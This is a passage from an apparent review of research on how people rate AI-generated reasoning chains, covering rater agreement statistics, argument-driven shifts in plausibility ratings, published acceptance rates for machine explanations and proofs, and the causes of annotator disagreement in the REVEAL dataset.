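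That conclusion depends partly on how strict the test is. Suppose ten people each have a 95% chance of agreeing with each of ten claims, independently. The chance that all ten agree on all ten claims is about 0.6%, although most people would say that this group shares a good deal of common sense. The conclusion also depends on predicted ratings, because no participant rated more than 50 claims and Whiting and Watts trained a model to predict the missing ratings before they searched for groups. The choice of claims matters too, since claims from campaign emails are likely to provoke disagreement.

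People agree more about some kinds of claims than others. Nguyen and colleagues report that facts score about 9 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale. People also share more common sense about the physical world than about social life, and about literal statements than about figures of speech. A chain about why ice melts should therefore be easier to judge by common sense than one about why somebody left a party.

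CSSLab found surprisingly little variation between demographic groups, including by race and political leaning. People who are good at reading others' emotions tended to have higher individual scores, which measure how often a person agrees with the majority and how often they correctly predict the majority's view. But the participants were English speakers on one website, mostly white and more often liberal than conservative on social issues. The form didn't define "other people", so a participant could have been thinking of neighbours, Americans or everyone on Earth.

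Nguyen and colleagues tested how stable the scores are by splitting the participants into random halves and scoring each claim twice. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.60. They interpret the imperfect match as evidence of real differences in what people believe, but small samples must explain some of it, because each half had only about 11 or 12 ratings per claim and a couple of unusual raters could change a score considerably. A standard correction for sample size gives a reliability of about 0.75 for the full set of ratings. As a rough guide, the same correction suggests that scores from two panels of three raters, a common panel size in studies of reasoning chains, would correlate at only about 0.3.

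The follow-up also put the two questions to 35 language models. Each model received a score, as each person did, and 25 of the 35 scored below the human median. The best, an open model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third. Most of these models are now several generations old. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean a model was wrong. Claude 3 Opus lost credit for disagreeing that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", but 9 of the 21 people who rated that statement also disagreed with it.

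The models also predicted poorly which claims people hold in common. When Nguyen and colleagues used each model to simulate a population of raters, the resulting scores correlated at most 0.43 with the human scores. A researcher therefore couldn't replace human raters with one of these models and expect it to identify the same claims as common sense.

### What happens when two annotators use both questions?

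In *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) adapted Whiting and Watts' questions to check a new dataset. They started from CommonsenseQA questions, which have one official answer, and looked for several plausible answers to each. One question is what a fox was looking for when it walked from the city into the forest. "Natural habitat" and "shelter from disturbances" are both reasonable answers. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the options for each question and sorted them into three correct and four incorrect.

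Two annotators then checked all 1,750 options for 250 questions. They saw whether the model had labelled each option correct or incorrect, and indicated whether they believed the label was right and whether most adults would agree, using everyday knowledge. They could answer yes, no or maybe, and had to explain every no or maybe.

The guidelines define common sense as what an average adult could reasonably be expected to know without formal education or technical expertise. An option plausible only under rare or contrived circumstances gets a "maybe". This rule addresses the weakness in West and colleagues' scale, which let raters accept something because it is sometimes true, but annotators still have to decide what counts as rare.

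Junias and Pacheco measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses such as "yes" and "maybe". It was 0.84 for the annotators' own judgments and 0.91 for their predictions about other adults. (The paper uses "awareness" for a person's own judgment and "consensus" for the prediction, which reverses Whiting and Watts' terms.)

These high figures may not reflect real agreement, because AC2, like AC1, can be high even when annotators answer at random. If both annotators ticked "yes" 90% of the time, "maybe" 5% and "no" 5% without reading the options, AC2 would be about 0.85 with the usual weights for ordered answers. The real annotators were checking labels that a model had already filtered, so "yes" was probably by far the most common answer. They could also see the labels, which may have nudged them both towards accepting them.

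The prediction question is also less informative here than in Whiting and Watts' survey, where they could compare each prediction with the views of about 23 people. Junias and Pacheco had two annotators, and agreement between them about what most adults think is weak evidence that they are right.

A third reviewer settled the disputes, and Junias and Pacheco then checked the dataset's final answers, which combine two options. The labels were right for 89.2% of items where both options should be plausible, but for only 73.6% of items where neither should be. Implausibility may be harder to establish, because people can often think of a situation in which an odd answer makes sense.

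### Can an argument make an answer plausible?

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how much a machine-written argument changes what people find plausible. They took 100 questions, half from CommonsenseQA and half from Social IQA, a test about social situations. For each question they used the official answer and one wrong answer. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote one argument that it was plausible and another that it was implausible.

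Raters scored each answer as impossible (1), technically possible (2), plausible (3), likely (4) or very likely (5). Five people rated each answer with the supporting argument, five with the opposing argument and five with both, for a total of 3,000 ratings. Palta and colleagues compared these with 1,000 ratings from their 2024 study of answer options, in which people rated the same answers without arguments.

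| Average rating | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, right answers | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQA, wrong answers | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA, right answers | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong answers | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

An opposing argument lowered the average rating of right answers by more than a point. A supporting argument raised the rating of wrong answers by almost half a point but, surprisingly, lowered the rating of right ones. Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers. On Social IQA, wrong answers with a supporting argument scored slightly higher than right answers with an opposing one.

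Palta and colleagues suggest that supporting arguments backfire because of how people normally talk. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers are expected to say as much as a listener needs and no more. When someone argues at length that an obvious answer is "plausible", a listener may conclude that it is *only* plausible. Unlike people, language models gave the same answers higher average ratings when shown supporting arguments, even for right answers. This fits an explanation based on human conversation but doesn't prove it.

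The ratings without arguments came from the earlier study, whose raters may also have used the scale differently. Comparing supporting with opposing arguments avoids this problem, because both sets of ratings are new. The average rating was between 0.6 and 1.1 points higher with a supporting argument than with an opposing one, depending on the test and the type of answer. The arguments clearly affected the ratings, though the size of the change from the original ratings is less certain.

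The study design also limits what the results can show about changing people's minds. Palta and colleagues found that answers with higher original ratings tended to rise less or fall more, and they call this anchoring. But the original ratings came from a separate study, so the new raters had no earlier rating of their own to anchor on. Averages of five ratings are also noisy, so an answer that scored unusually high the first time will tend to score lower the second time, with or without an argument.

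### Suggestible, or just imagining more?

The shifts could mean that people are too easily persuaded, even about everyday life, and Palta and colleagues warn that people may trust a model's argument over their own knowledge. But they also point out that the arguments draw attention to circumstances that would make an answer more or less likely, rather than adding evidence about the situation. A careful rater might want to consider those circumstances anyway.

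One of their questions asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The official answer is a bedroom, and the argument against it is that people in many households share one. A rater who had pictured someone with their own room could reasonably lower their rating after reading this, because shared bedrooms are common and the question doesn't rule them out.

Other arguments should have less effect. Palta and colleagues mention that a dropped glass might bounce if it lands on a trampoline. Most people already know this, and know that glasses rarely land on trampolines. A rater who moved "the glass bounces" from technically possible to likely after reading this would be confusing how easy something is to imagine with how often it happens.

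The evidence that raters are suggestible is that their verdicts on the same answer depended on which side GPT-4o had argued. The two groups' average ratings can't both be the best estimate. But each rater might have responded sensibly to the argument they saw, just as an honest juror who hears only the prosecution will lean towards a conviction. The fault would then lie mainly with the one-sided presentation.

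When raters saw both arguments, wrong answers ended up within 0.2 points of their original ratings, as one would expect if people had weighed the two sides and found nothing new. Right answers stayed about 0.7 points below their original ratings. Raters may have noticed real exceptions they had overlooked, or they may have taken the debate itself as a sign that the answer was doubtful, and these ratings don't settle which.

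A better test would be to ask raters to list the circumstances that matter before they read an argument. If only raters who had missed the circumstance in the argument changed their ratings, the imagination explanation would look right. If raters who had already listed it changed their ratings, they would be giving it extra weight just because someone had repeated it. Researchers could also tell some raters how common the circumstance is, such as how many people share a bedroom, and check whether the shift in ratings matched the facts.

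Both explanations create the same problem for judging reasoning chains, because a chain is itself an argument for an answer. A researcher who wants to know how plausible a step seemed to a rater beforehand has to ask before showing them the rest of the chain.

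## How often do people accept machine-generated chains?

Published acceptance rates for machine-generated chains range from under 10% to almost 80%, mainly because researchers produced the chains in different ways and asked raters different questions. Three older studies describe their methods well enough to show this, although much better systems have since replaced the ones they tested.

### Chains from a search program

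Jhamtani and Clark used a search program, not a language model, to produce the chains in eQASC. For each question and its correct answer, the program retrieved 20 sentences that shared words with them from a collection of 17 million. It then paired each sentence with up to four others, again by shared words, and kept the ten pairs with the best search scores. The program did not check whether the two sentences in a pair made sense together. One chain, meant to explain that bats spread seeds, consists of "Insects and bats do it" and "Insects spread disease and destroy crops".

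Of the 98,780 chains, 25,947 (26%) counted as valid, meaning that at least two of their three raters said the two facts together made a reasonable chain. Each question had about ten chains, and 24% of the questions had no valid chain.

The workers' instructions were strict about missing facts. In one example, the premises are that snow leopards' coats have thick fur and that thick fur protects animals in winter, and the conclusion is that the coats protect from the cold. The instructions classify this chain as incomplete because it leaves out the fact that winter is cold. Under Weir and colleagues' rules, a rater could accept it, since a 10-year-old would fill that gap.

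If a worker said that one fact was enough by itself, this counted against the chain, even though the form worded that response as a "yes". That makes sense for a dataset about combining two facts, but it means some of the 74% of chains that failed contained good support for the answer.

Jhamtani and Clark then repeated the procedure with questions from OpenBookQA, another science test, and called the result eOBQA. Workers judged the top two chains for each question, 998 chains in all, and found only 9.5% valid. They used the same form as before, so they had probably not become stricter. The rate may have been lower because some OpenBookQA questions had no valid chain to find, whereas every question in the first set came from two facts in the collection and so always had one.

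### Chains that the system had already checked

Entailer is a language model that builds a chain backwards from a possible answer. It generates several sets of premises, itself scores whether each premise is true and whether the answer follows, and keeps the set with the highest combined score. The human raters later judged much the same two things, so they saw only chains that had already scored well on a similar test.

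The raters were six people from the developers' institute, the Allen Institute for AI. For each of 100 OpenBookQA questions, they compared Entailer's chain with an explanation from Macaw, an earlier system by two of the same researchers. The two explanations appeared in random order, and the raters didn't know that two systems were involved. They answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to four questions about each explanation, then chose the explanation they preferred.

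*Entailer* reports that raters said the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's chains, compared with 34% of Macaw's explanations. They judged about 90% of Entailer's premises correct and were unsure about nearly all the rest. They preferred Entailer's explanation 57% of the time and Macaw's 23%.

All 100 answers in the human evaluation were correct, so it did not cover the chains Entailer produces for wrong answers. Entailer gets about a quarter of OpenBookQA questions wrong, and its chains for those answers can read quite well. In one, the premises are that cooking food requires heating it and that fire can be used to heat things, and the conclusion is that cooking food requires a fire.

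The raters also judged only chains with a single inference, although the paper's abstract gives the 70% figure straight after describing multistep chains. When the researchers let Entailer build chains up to three levels deep, 338 of its 500 chains for OpenBookQA had more than one level.

With 100 chains, sampling error is about 9 points either way, which is too small to explain the lead over Macaw. The contribution of self-checking to that lead is less clear, because the researchers did not ask people to rate unchecked Entailer chains. They assumed these would be worse.

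### GPT-3's explanations and people's

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 questions with their correct answers and asked it to explain each answer, which it usually did in a sentence or two. The questions came from CommonsenseQA and from SNLI, which asks whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

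Three crowd workers then judged each explanation acceptable or not. The instructions told them to treat the given answer as correct even if they disagreed with it, and the form hid the other options. Wiegreffe and colleagues had found in pilot studies that they themselves judged explanations unfairly when they disagreed with the answer.

At least two of the three workers accepted 77.9% of the explanations for CommonsenseQA, but all three accepted only 46.3%. For SNLI, the figures were 51.0% and 31.5%. These rates cover 1,241 CommonsenseQA questions and 1,250 SNLI questions, according to the published vote counts.

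Workers also rated explanations that people had written for the same questions. CoS-E and ECQA contain human explanations for CommonsenseQA, and e-SNLI contains them for SNLI. The table shows the share of individual votes that were "acceptable". These figures were calculated from rounded average scores, so they are accurate only to within two or three points. The table also shows which explanation workers preferred when they saw a human one beside GPT-3's.

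| Human collection | "Acceptable" votes: human | "Acceptable" votes: GPT-3 | Preferred human | Tie | Preferred GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 5% | 75% | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| ECQA | 55% | 75% | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | 85% | 50% | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-3's large lead over CoS-E reflects the poor quality of CoS-E's explanations more than the quality of GPT-3's. To explain why applying for a job results in being employed, a CoS-E writer put "being employed applying for job". GPT-3 wrote that applying for a job can result in being employed, "which is a positive outcome". All three workers preferred GPT-3's version, though it also explains hardly anything. Across all the explanations, acceptability had a correlation of 0.31 with grammar and only 0.05 with whether the explanation added new information.

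The ECQA result is harder to interpret. ECQA's writers explained why the other options were wrong, and workers who couldn't see those options may have found this pointless. The workers also agreed barely more than expected by chance on which ECQA explanations were acceptable (alpha = 0.04).

For *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), by Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, one author sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by whether they gave background knowledge beyond the question and answer, and 88.45% gave none. About half of these only gave away the answer, and the rest didn't even do that. For example, the full explanation of why someone would like a large house is "This word is most relevant". Three colleagues independently sorted 100 of the explanations, and agreement on background knowledge had a kappa of 0.65. *REV* (2022) also describes many CoS-E explanations as noisy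 or uninformative.

Crowd workers were more generous. Sun and colleagues showed them the CoS-E and ECQA explanations for 120 questions side by side, and the workers judged by majority vote that 30.0% of the CoS-E explanations added background knowledge. When a small language model's explanations replaced ECQA's for the same questions, the figure for CoS-E rose to 45.8%. Some of that difference may be noise, but a weak explanation seems to look better next to another weak one. Entailer may have benefited in the same way from being compared with Macaw.

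"As good as a human explanation" is therefore a low standard when the human explanations come from CoS-E. A machine could easily write better ones that still teach readers nothing.

### Newer models, harder questions

Newer models are far more capable than GPT-3, but their acceptance rates aren't always higher, because researchers now give them much harder problems and ask experts to check the results.

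For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians, most with advanced degrees, checked every step against the official solutions, and each annotation went through three rounds of review. They accepted a step only if it was correct and properly justified, and rejected any step that relied on an earlier mistake. They accepted 1,080 of 1,860 steps, or 58%. For Claude, they accepted more than half of the steps, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

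More capable models than these already existed at the time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that former medallists graded its proofs.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted how many solutions with the right answer used unsound reasoning. The count was 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Depending on the model, between 52% and 86% of the right answers had sound reasoning.

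Mang and colleagues chose an unusual set of 32 questions, on which a small model had reached the right answer at least once but never by sound reasoning, so the questions probably lend themselves to lucky guesses. Their standard was also strict. For example, they counted it as a fault to divide by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero, even if the answer showed that it wasn't.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written proofs through a process resembling journal peer review. They gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and received 39 proofs. At least two specialists refereed each proof without knowing which system had written it, and editors combined their reports into one verdict. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

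A referee could still pass a proof with a mistake if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it and that nobody would need to check the correction. Pandit and colleagues' raters would have failed the same proof. But the problems were hard by design, since several leading models had already failed to solve any of them in shorter attempts.

### The rates side by side

The table collects the main rates.

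| Chains | Who judged | What they had to decide | Voting rule | Number judged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved pairs of facts, eQASC (Jhamtani and Clark) | Crowd workers | Do the two facts together make a reasonable chain? | Two of three | 98,780 chains | 26% |
| Retrieved pairs of facts, eOBQA (Jhamtani and Clark) | Crowd workers | The same | Two of three | 998 chains | 9.5% |
| One-step chains (*Entailer*) | Six people from the developers' institute | Does the conclusion clearly follow? | None; share of "yes" answers | 100 chains | Over 70% |
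| Macaw's explanations (*Entailer*) | The same six | The same | None; share of "yes" answers | 100 explanations | 34% |
| GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA (Wiegreffe and colleagues) | Crowd workers | Is the explanation acceptable? | Two of three / three of three | 1,241 explanations | 77.9% / 46.3% |
| GPT-3 on SNLI (Wiegreffe and colleagues) | Crowd workers | The same | Two of three / three of three | 1,250 explanations | 51.0% / 31.5% |
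| Steps by three 2025 models (Pandit and colleagues) | Mathematicians | Is the step correct, justified and free of earlier errors? | One annotation, then three reviews | 1,860 steps | 58% |
| Whole solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 (Pandit and colleagues) | Mathematicians | Is every step right? | The same | 72 solutions | 6% |
| Research proofs by four systems (Abouzaid and colleagues) | Specialist referees | Does the proof need minor revisions at most? | Editors' verdict on two or three reports | 10 problems, up to four proofs each | 7 problems with a passing proof |

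The last column is safest for comparing rows from the same study, such as Entailer and Macaw. Ranking all the systems by it would be a mistake, because GPT-3 would place above GPT-5, and GPT-3's figure differs by 30 points between the two voting rules.

The unit in the last column also varies, and a ratio that looks like an acceptance rate may not be one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project that used AI screening, then human experts, to go through 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that a database listed as open. The project classed 13 as "addressed", but for eight of these it had found a solution already in the literature. Some of the other problems may not have been open either, so 13 out of 700 isn't the success rate of the AI's proofs.

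### What happens before anyone votes

Filtering can change the acceptance rate more than a better model does. Wiegreffe and colleagues generated five explanations for each question and trained a second model to pick the one people were most likely to accept. On the CommonsenseQA test questions, all three workers accepted about 31% of explanations picked at random and 60% of those picked by the trained filter. A perfect filter would have reached 82%. GPT-3 wrote all the explanations, so these differences come entirely from selection.

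In *Critical or Compliant?*, the researchers replaced any chain that failed, so the finished set's 100% acceptance rate doesn't measure how often the model produces acceptable chains. Weir and colleagues' 27%, by contrast, comes from unfiltered proposals.

The 77.9% rate also covers only explanations of correct answers, because GPT-3 was given the correct answer to each question. When GPT-3 answered the CommonsenseQA questions itself, it got only 50.8% right. Yet workers gave its explanations the same average acceptability score whether or not it would have answered the question correctly. A user who asks GPT-3 a question gets an explanation of whatever answer it gives, which would be wrong about half the time, so the 77.9% rate doesn't apply to that user.

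### How much the question asks for

How often raters accept the same material can depend on what they are asked to check. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), medical experts passed three leading models on 100% of the criteria for style and 87.5% of those for following instructions, but on fewer than 45% of those for clinical reasoning. An overall pass rate would therefore depend on how many of the criteria were about style.

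Acceptance rates also differ between studies that use different criteria. The CLUE study asked about common sense and reports a rate of 64.86%. REVEAL-Eval required a chain to be fully correct and its facts to be traceable to a source, and 200 of 1,002 chains (about 20%) passed. The studies also used different chains and raters, but requiring sources would lower almost any acceptance rate.

*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) used an even more demanding question. Its annotators had to decide whether each part of a medical chain was clinically appropriate, supported by the case and safe to trust, and to reject plausible-sounding statements that left out an important qualification. This seems right for medicine, where such an omission could hurt someone. A crowd worker asked whether the same statement was "acceptable" could reasonably say yes.

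### Longer chains have more places to fail

Raters tend to accept longer chains less often, even if the steps are equally good, because each additional step gives them another chance to doubt the chain. If a rater accepts each step with a probability of 90%, independently of the other steps, a one-step chain has a 90% chance of passing, but a five-step chain has only about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing at every step.

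The steps in a real solution aren't independent. Solutions in Pandit and colleagues' study averaged about nine steps. If each step independently had a 58% chance of being right, under 1% of nine-step solutions would be right throughout. About 6% of Claude's were, even though Claude had the lowest share of correct steps of the three models and wrote the most steps. Under the study's rules, a step that depends on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong, so wrong steps cluster in some solutions while others have none.

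A long chain can also pass on most of its steps and fail on the one that matters. Abouzaid and colleagues' referees often noticed that the AI systems worked through the routine parts of a proof in great detail but rushed through the hardest part, sometimes only appealing to "standard arguments". The routine detail would raise a step-by-step acceptance rate even if the proof failed at the hardest part.

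The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that longer chains are more likely to contain a logical error. In one analysis of the model DeepSeek-R1 on medical cases, responses under 5,000 characters were correct much more often than longer ones. Length may not be the cause, because a model tends to write more when a case is difficult or its confidence is low.

### How many votes a chain needs

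Suppose three raters judge a chain, and each independently has a 70% chance of accepting it. The chance that all three accept is 0.7³ = 0.343. The chance that exactly two accept is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the chance that a majority accepts is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. The same raters would therefore give an acceptance rate of 78% if a chain needs a majority and 34% if it needs all three.

At least two of three workers accepted 77.9% of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, and all three accepted 46.3%. If the votes were independent, that majority rate would imply about 34% unanimity. The gap is wider for SNLI, where the majority rate was 51.0% and the unanimous rate was 31.5%, compared with about 13% if the votes were independent. Some explanations evidently appealed to nearly everyone and others to almost nobody, so the three votes on an explanation tended to agree. This is mildly reassuring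 because it means the workers were responding to something in the explanations.

A majority rule can also exaggerate differences between systems. Suppose three people vote independently on each chain, and each person has a 70% chance of accepting a chain from one system and a 30% chance of accepting a chain from another. The majority would accept 78.4% of the first system's chains and 21.6% of the second's, so a 40-point gap becomes 56.8 points.

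The acceptance rate in eQASC would also depend heavily on how many workers must accept a chain. Jhamtani and Clark report that pairs of workers agreed on 74% of chains, with a kappa of 0.37. Combined with the majority acceptance rate of 26%, these figures imply that a single worker accepted about 29% of chains and that all three accepted only about 11%.

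## Why do raters disagree about the same chain?

Vote counts show how often raters disagree about a chain, but explaining the disagreement requires knowing what each rater was thinking. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* introduced REVEAL, the dataset with the fullest record of raters' thinking. Its raters wrote a reason for every verdict, and Jacovi and colleagues then re-examined the steps they disagreed about most.

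### How the REVEAL raters judged a chain

The chains came from three language models, GPT-3 and Google's Flan-PaLM and Flan-UL2, and averaged between three and four steps. Some questions were yes-or-no and needed background knowledge, some required linking two facts from Wikipedia, and some were about whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The rest were Fermi problems, which require a rough estimate, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

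Raters answered up to four questions about each step:

1. Is the step relevant to the question? An irrelevant step doesn't make the chain incorrect.
2. Does the step bring in new information, draw an inference from the question or earlier steps, or do both?
3. If it brings in information, does a given Wikipedia paragraph fully support it, partially support it, contradict it or leave it unsupported?
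4. If it draws an inference, is the inference correct, assuming that every fact in the chain is true?

For the third question, raters read up to three paragraphs in turn and stopped at the first one that fully supported or contradicted the step. An example for the fourth question is the chain "Texas has 39.53 million people, California has 39.24 million, so Texas has the bigger population." The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference counts as correct because it follows from the figures given.

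Raters checked facts and logic in separate jobs because Jacovi and colleagues thought each task would interfere with the other. Checking a fact requires comparing a single claim closely with a paragraph, while checking an inference requires keeping the whole argument in mind. The split also meant that raters never had to decide whether a false fact should count against a good inference, as they would with the earlier chain about whales and gills.

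The researchers selected and trained 13 raters over three pilot rounds. Five of them judged each chain for each job, except that the researchers filled in about 5% of the labels themselves. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones. About 15% of the logical steps in the main part of the dataset were incorrect. At that rate, an alpha of 0.46 means that when one rater rejected a logical step, a second would reject it only about 54% of the time.

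The equivalent figure for step soundness in the study by Chu and colleagues was about 75%. The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. Chu and colleagues had screened out unsuitable questions, though the two screeners disagreed about 9% of them. About a quarter of REVEAL's questions are Fermi problems, which by design have no clear right answer.

In 18% of the REVEAL chains, at least one step had no label that three or more of its five raters chose. For example, two raters might say that a paragraph partially supports a step, two that it contradicts the step and one that it fully supports it. Jacovi and colleagues put these 224 chains into a separate set, REVEAL-Open. The earlier figure of about 20% fully correct chains comes from the other 1,002, called REVEAL-Eval, so it leaves out the most disputed chains.

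This rule detects disputes about facts more easily than disputes about logic. Raters had four labels for factual support but only two for an inference, "correct" and "incorrect". When five people choose between two labels, at least three will always agree, so even a three-to-two split over an inference counted as agreement. A logical step could lack a majority only if some raters gave no verdict on its logic, perhaps because they thought the step was irrelevant or purely factual. This is probably why the rule caught about 8% of factual steps but only 3% of logical ones, even though alpha was nearly the same for both.

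### What the disputed steps had in common

Jacovi and colleagues read each disputed step along with the raters' labels and comments, and assigned it one or more of 13 causes. The table leaves out three rare causes.

| Cause | Factual steps (199) | Logical steps (52) | What raters disagreed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 26% | 15% | Whether to fill in something obvious that the text leaves out |
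| Unclear rating categories | 24% | – | Whether the support is partial or missing |
| Specialist knowledge | 13% | 8% | Whether something like a rule of a sport is general knowledge |
| Insufficient hedging | 13% | – | Whether an approximate figure needs an "about" |
| Unclear reference | 13% | 31% | What a name or standard refers to |
| Averages and ranges | 10% | – | Whether one number can represent a range |
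| Mismatched times | 10% | 2% | Whether "Maradona is a soccer player" is right about a retired player |
| Calculation or units | – | 42% | Whether a sum or conversion that is hard to check is right |
| Invalid earlier step | Under 1% | 29% | Whether a step inherits an earlier mistake |
| Disputed relevance | – | 23% | Whether a borderline or confusing step helps |

The disputed logical steps had an average of 1.5 causes of difficulty each, so some were difficult in more than one way. The researchers assigned these causes themselves, and a feature that makes a step difficult isn't necessarily the reason a particular rater rejected it.

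Under "world knowledge", some raters assumed that a civil war takes place within a single country, or that an animal with prey is a predator, and others didn't. Presumably they all knew what a civil war is, but the form's instructions were to judge the claim strictly by the evidence, and a rater who took this literally would not add even an obvious fact. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that clearer guidance on when to use world knowledge would help.

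Raters can disagree about whether a step is partially supported or unsupported because REVEAL's definitions depend on which information is important. A paragraph partially supports a step if it supports all the important information in it, and leaves the step unsupported if some important information lacks support. One step in the agreed part of the dataset states that a windmill dunk is part of basketball, not hockey, and the paragraph confirms only the part about basketball. Raters settled on "unsupported", but someone who thought the remark about hockey unimportant could reasonably have chosen "partially". Either rating keeps the chain from being fully correct, since every factual step needs full support. Every rater might therefore have failed some of REVEAL's most disputed steps.

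Raters can disagree about a calculation even when the arithmetic is right. A sample chain from the pilot rounds estimates the total of all US salaries by multiplying income per person, $63,051, by 123 million full-time employees. The multiplication is right, and Jacovi and colleagues list the chain as correct. But income per person is an average over everybody, including children and retired people, so multiplying it by the number of employees doesn't give their total salaries. Raters who check only the multiplication will accept the step, but those who also check whether income per person is the right figure to use may reject it.

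Another sample chain shows how an early mistake can cause trouble later:

- A black widow is a spider.
- Peaches are a fruit.
- So a black widow would have use for peaches.
- So the answer is yes.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two, but the fourth follows from the third. Under the researchers' rules, the logic of a step after an incorrect inference is undefined, but raters could choose only "correct" or "incorrect" on the form. One rater could accept the fourth step because it follows from the third, and another could reject it because the third is wrong.

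The form's question and answer options also use different standards. The question is whether an inference is "consistent with the previous steps", but the answer options are about whether it is correct. The third step is consistent with the first two, since nothing about spiders or fruit rules out a spider having a use for peaches, but they give no reason to believe it. A careful rater could therefore accept the step based on the question or reject it based on the answers.

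*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models reason about altered versions of familiar puzzles, told its raters to mark an inherited mistake only when a step's premise came directly from an earlier faulty conclusion, and to mark an error whenever they were unsure. REVEAL's raters had to decide for themselves how to handle inherited mistakes and uncertain cases. The three *PHANTOM RECALL* raters agreed 89% to 93% of the time, but these are raw percentages, so they can't be compared with REVEAL's alphas.

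### Which disagreements are mistakes?

The causes of disagreement explain what makes a step difficult, but anyone using the verdicts also needs to know whether either rater was wrong. Disagreements can be sorted into five kinds to help determine this.

| Kind | What happens | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater misreads, miscalculates or ticks the wrong box | Someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth marks this false | A second look |
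| Ambiguous text | The step has more than one meaning | "Westworld was directed by Jonathan Nolan" could be about the film or the television series | Rewriting the step |
| Different thresholds | Raters see the same gap but differ on whether it matters | A step gives the world's population as about 7.5 billion and the source says 7.55 billion | A rule about how much is too much |
| Different knowledge | One rater knows something that the other doesn't | The source says "ACM" and the step says "Association for Computing Machinery" | Supplying the fact |
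| Different legitimate readings | Raters understand the text and know the same facts, but take the task differently | The salary calculation | Choosing a reading for them |

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a statistical version of a similar idea, which they adapted from survey research and psychological testing. In its basic form, the label that rater *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

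label = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ is error from the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the rater's lasting tendency and σᵢⱼₜ is a momentary lapse. Ambiguous text belongs under β. Thresholds and knowledge mostly belong under ρ, and slips under σ. Multiple legitimate readings of an item don't fit this equation, because it gives each item one true label. Chew and colleagues therefore extend the model so that the true label can differ from rater to rater.

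The equation also shows that, to identify slips directly, researchers would need the same person to judge the same item twice. A strict rater will probably be strict both times, but a rater who was tired the first time may give a different answer the second time. REVEAL has only one verdict per rater for each label, so researchers can't use it to tell ρ from σ directly.

Slips hardly feature among REVEAL's 13 causes of disagreement, probably partly because it used five raters. With five raters, a single slip can't turn a unanimous verdict into one without a majority. RDTE had two raters judge each chain, so one slip was enough to cause a disagreement, and Weir and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to slips. Even if raters are equally careful, disagreements between two raters will more often come from carelessness, and less often from real difficulty, than bad splits among five.

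This sorting also puts "world knowledge," REVEAL's most common factual cause of disagreement, under differences in standards rather than knowledge. Raters who decline to add that civil wars happen within one country are applying a stricter standard. People differ in what they count as common sense, so some of these cases may involve a difference in knowledge. Hiring better-informed raters wouldn't help with the others.

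Thresholds seem to matter in other studies too. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) compared a human rater's verdicts on reasoning chains with a language model's. Most disagreements were about borderline chains, such as ones that began well but left out a key step, took an unsupported shortcut or only partly justified a correct answer. A difference in strictness would produce this pattern, but the comparison is weak evidence about why two people disagree, because one of the raters was a model.

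### Do people have reasoning styles?

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) suggests that raters may also disagree because they have different "reasoning styles". Eight people judged steps that the language model Falcon had written for maths problems, common-sense questions and puzzles about flipped coins. They marked each step for relevance, arithmetic, logical consistency and overall correctness, and their agreement varied widely.

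Agreement about the arithmetic also varied widely, more likely because raters made mistakes than because of style. Raters were instructed to check only the calculation, which is right or wrong however it is written. Some may also have ignored this instruction and marked down calculations that were correct but irrelevant. For instance, one sample solution works out what Mr Doe paid for concert tickets when the problem asks about Mr Benson.

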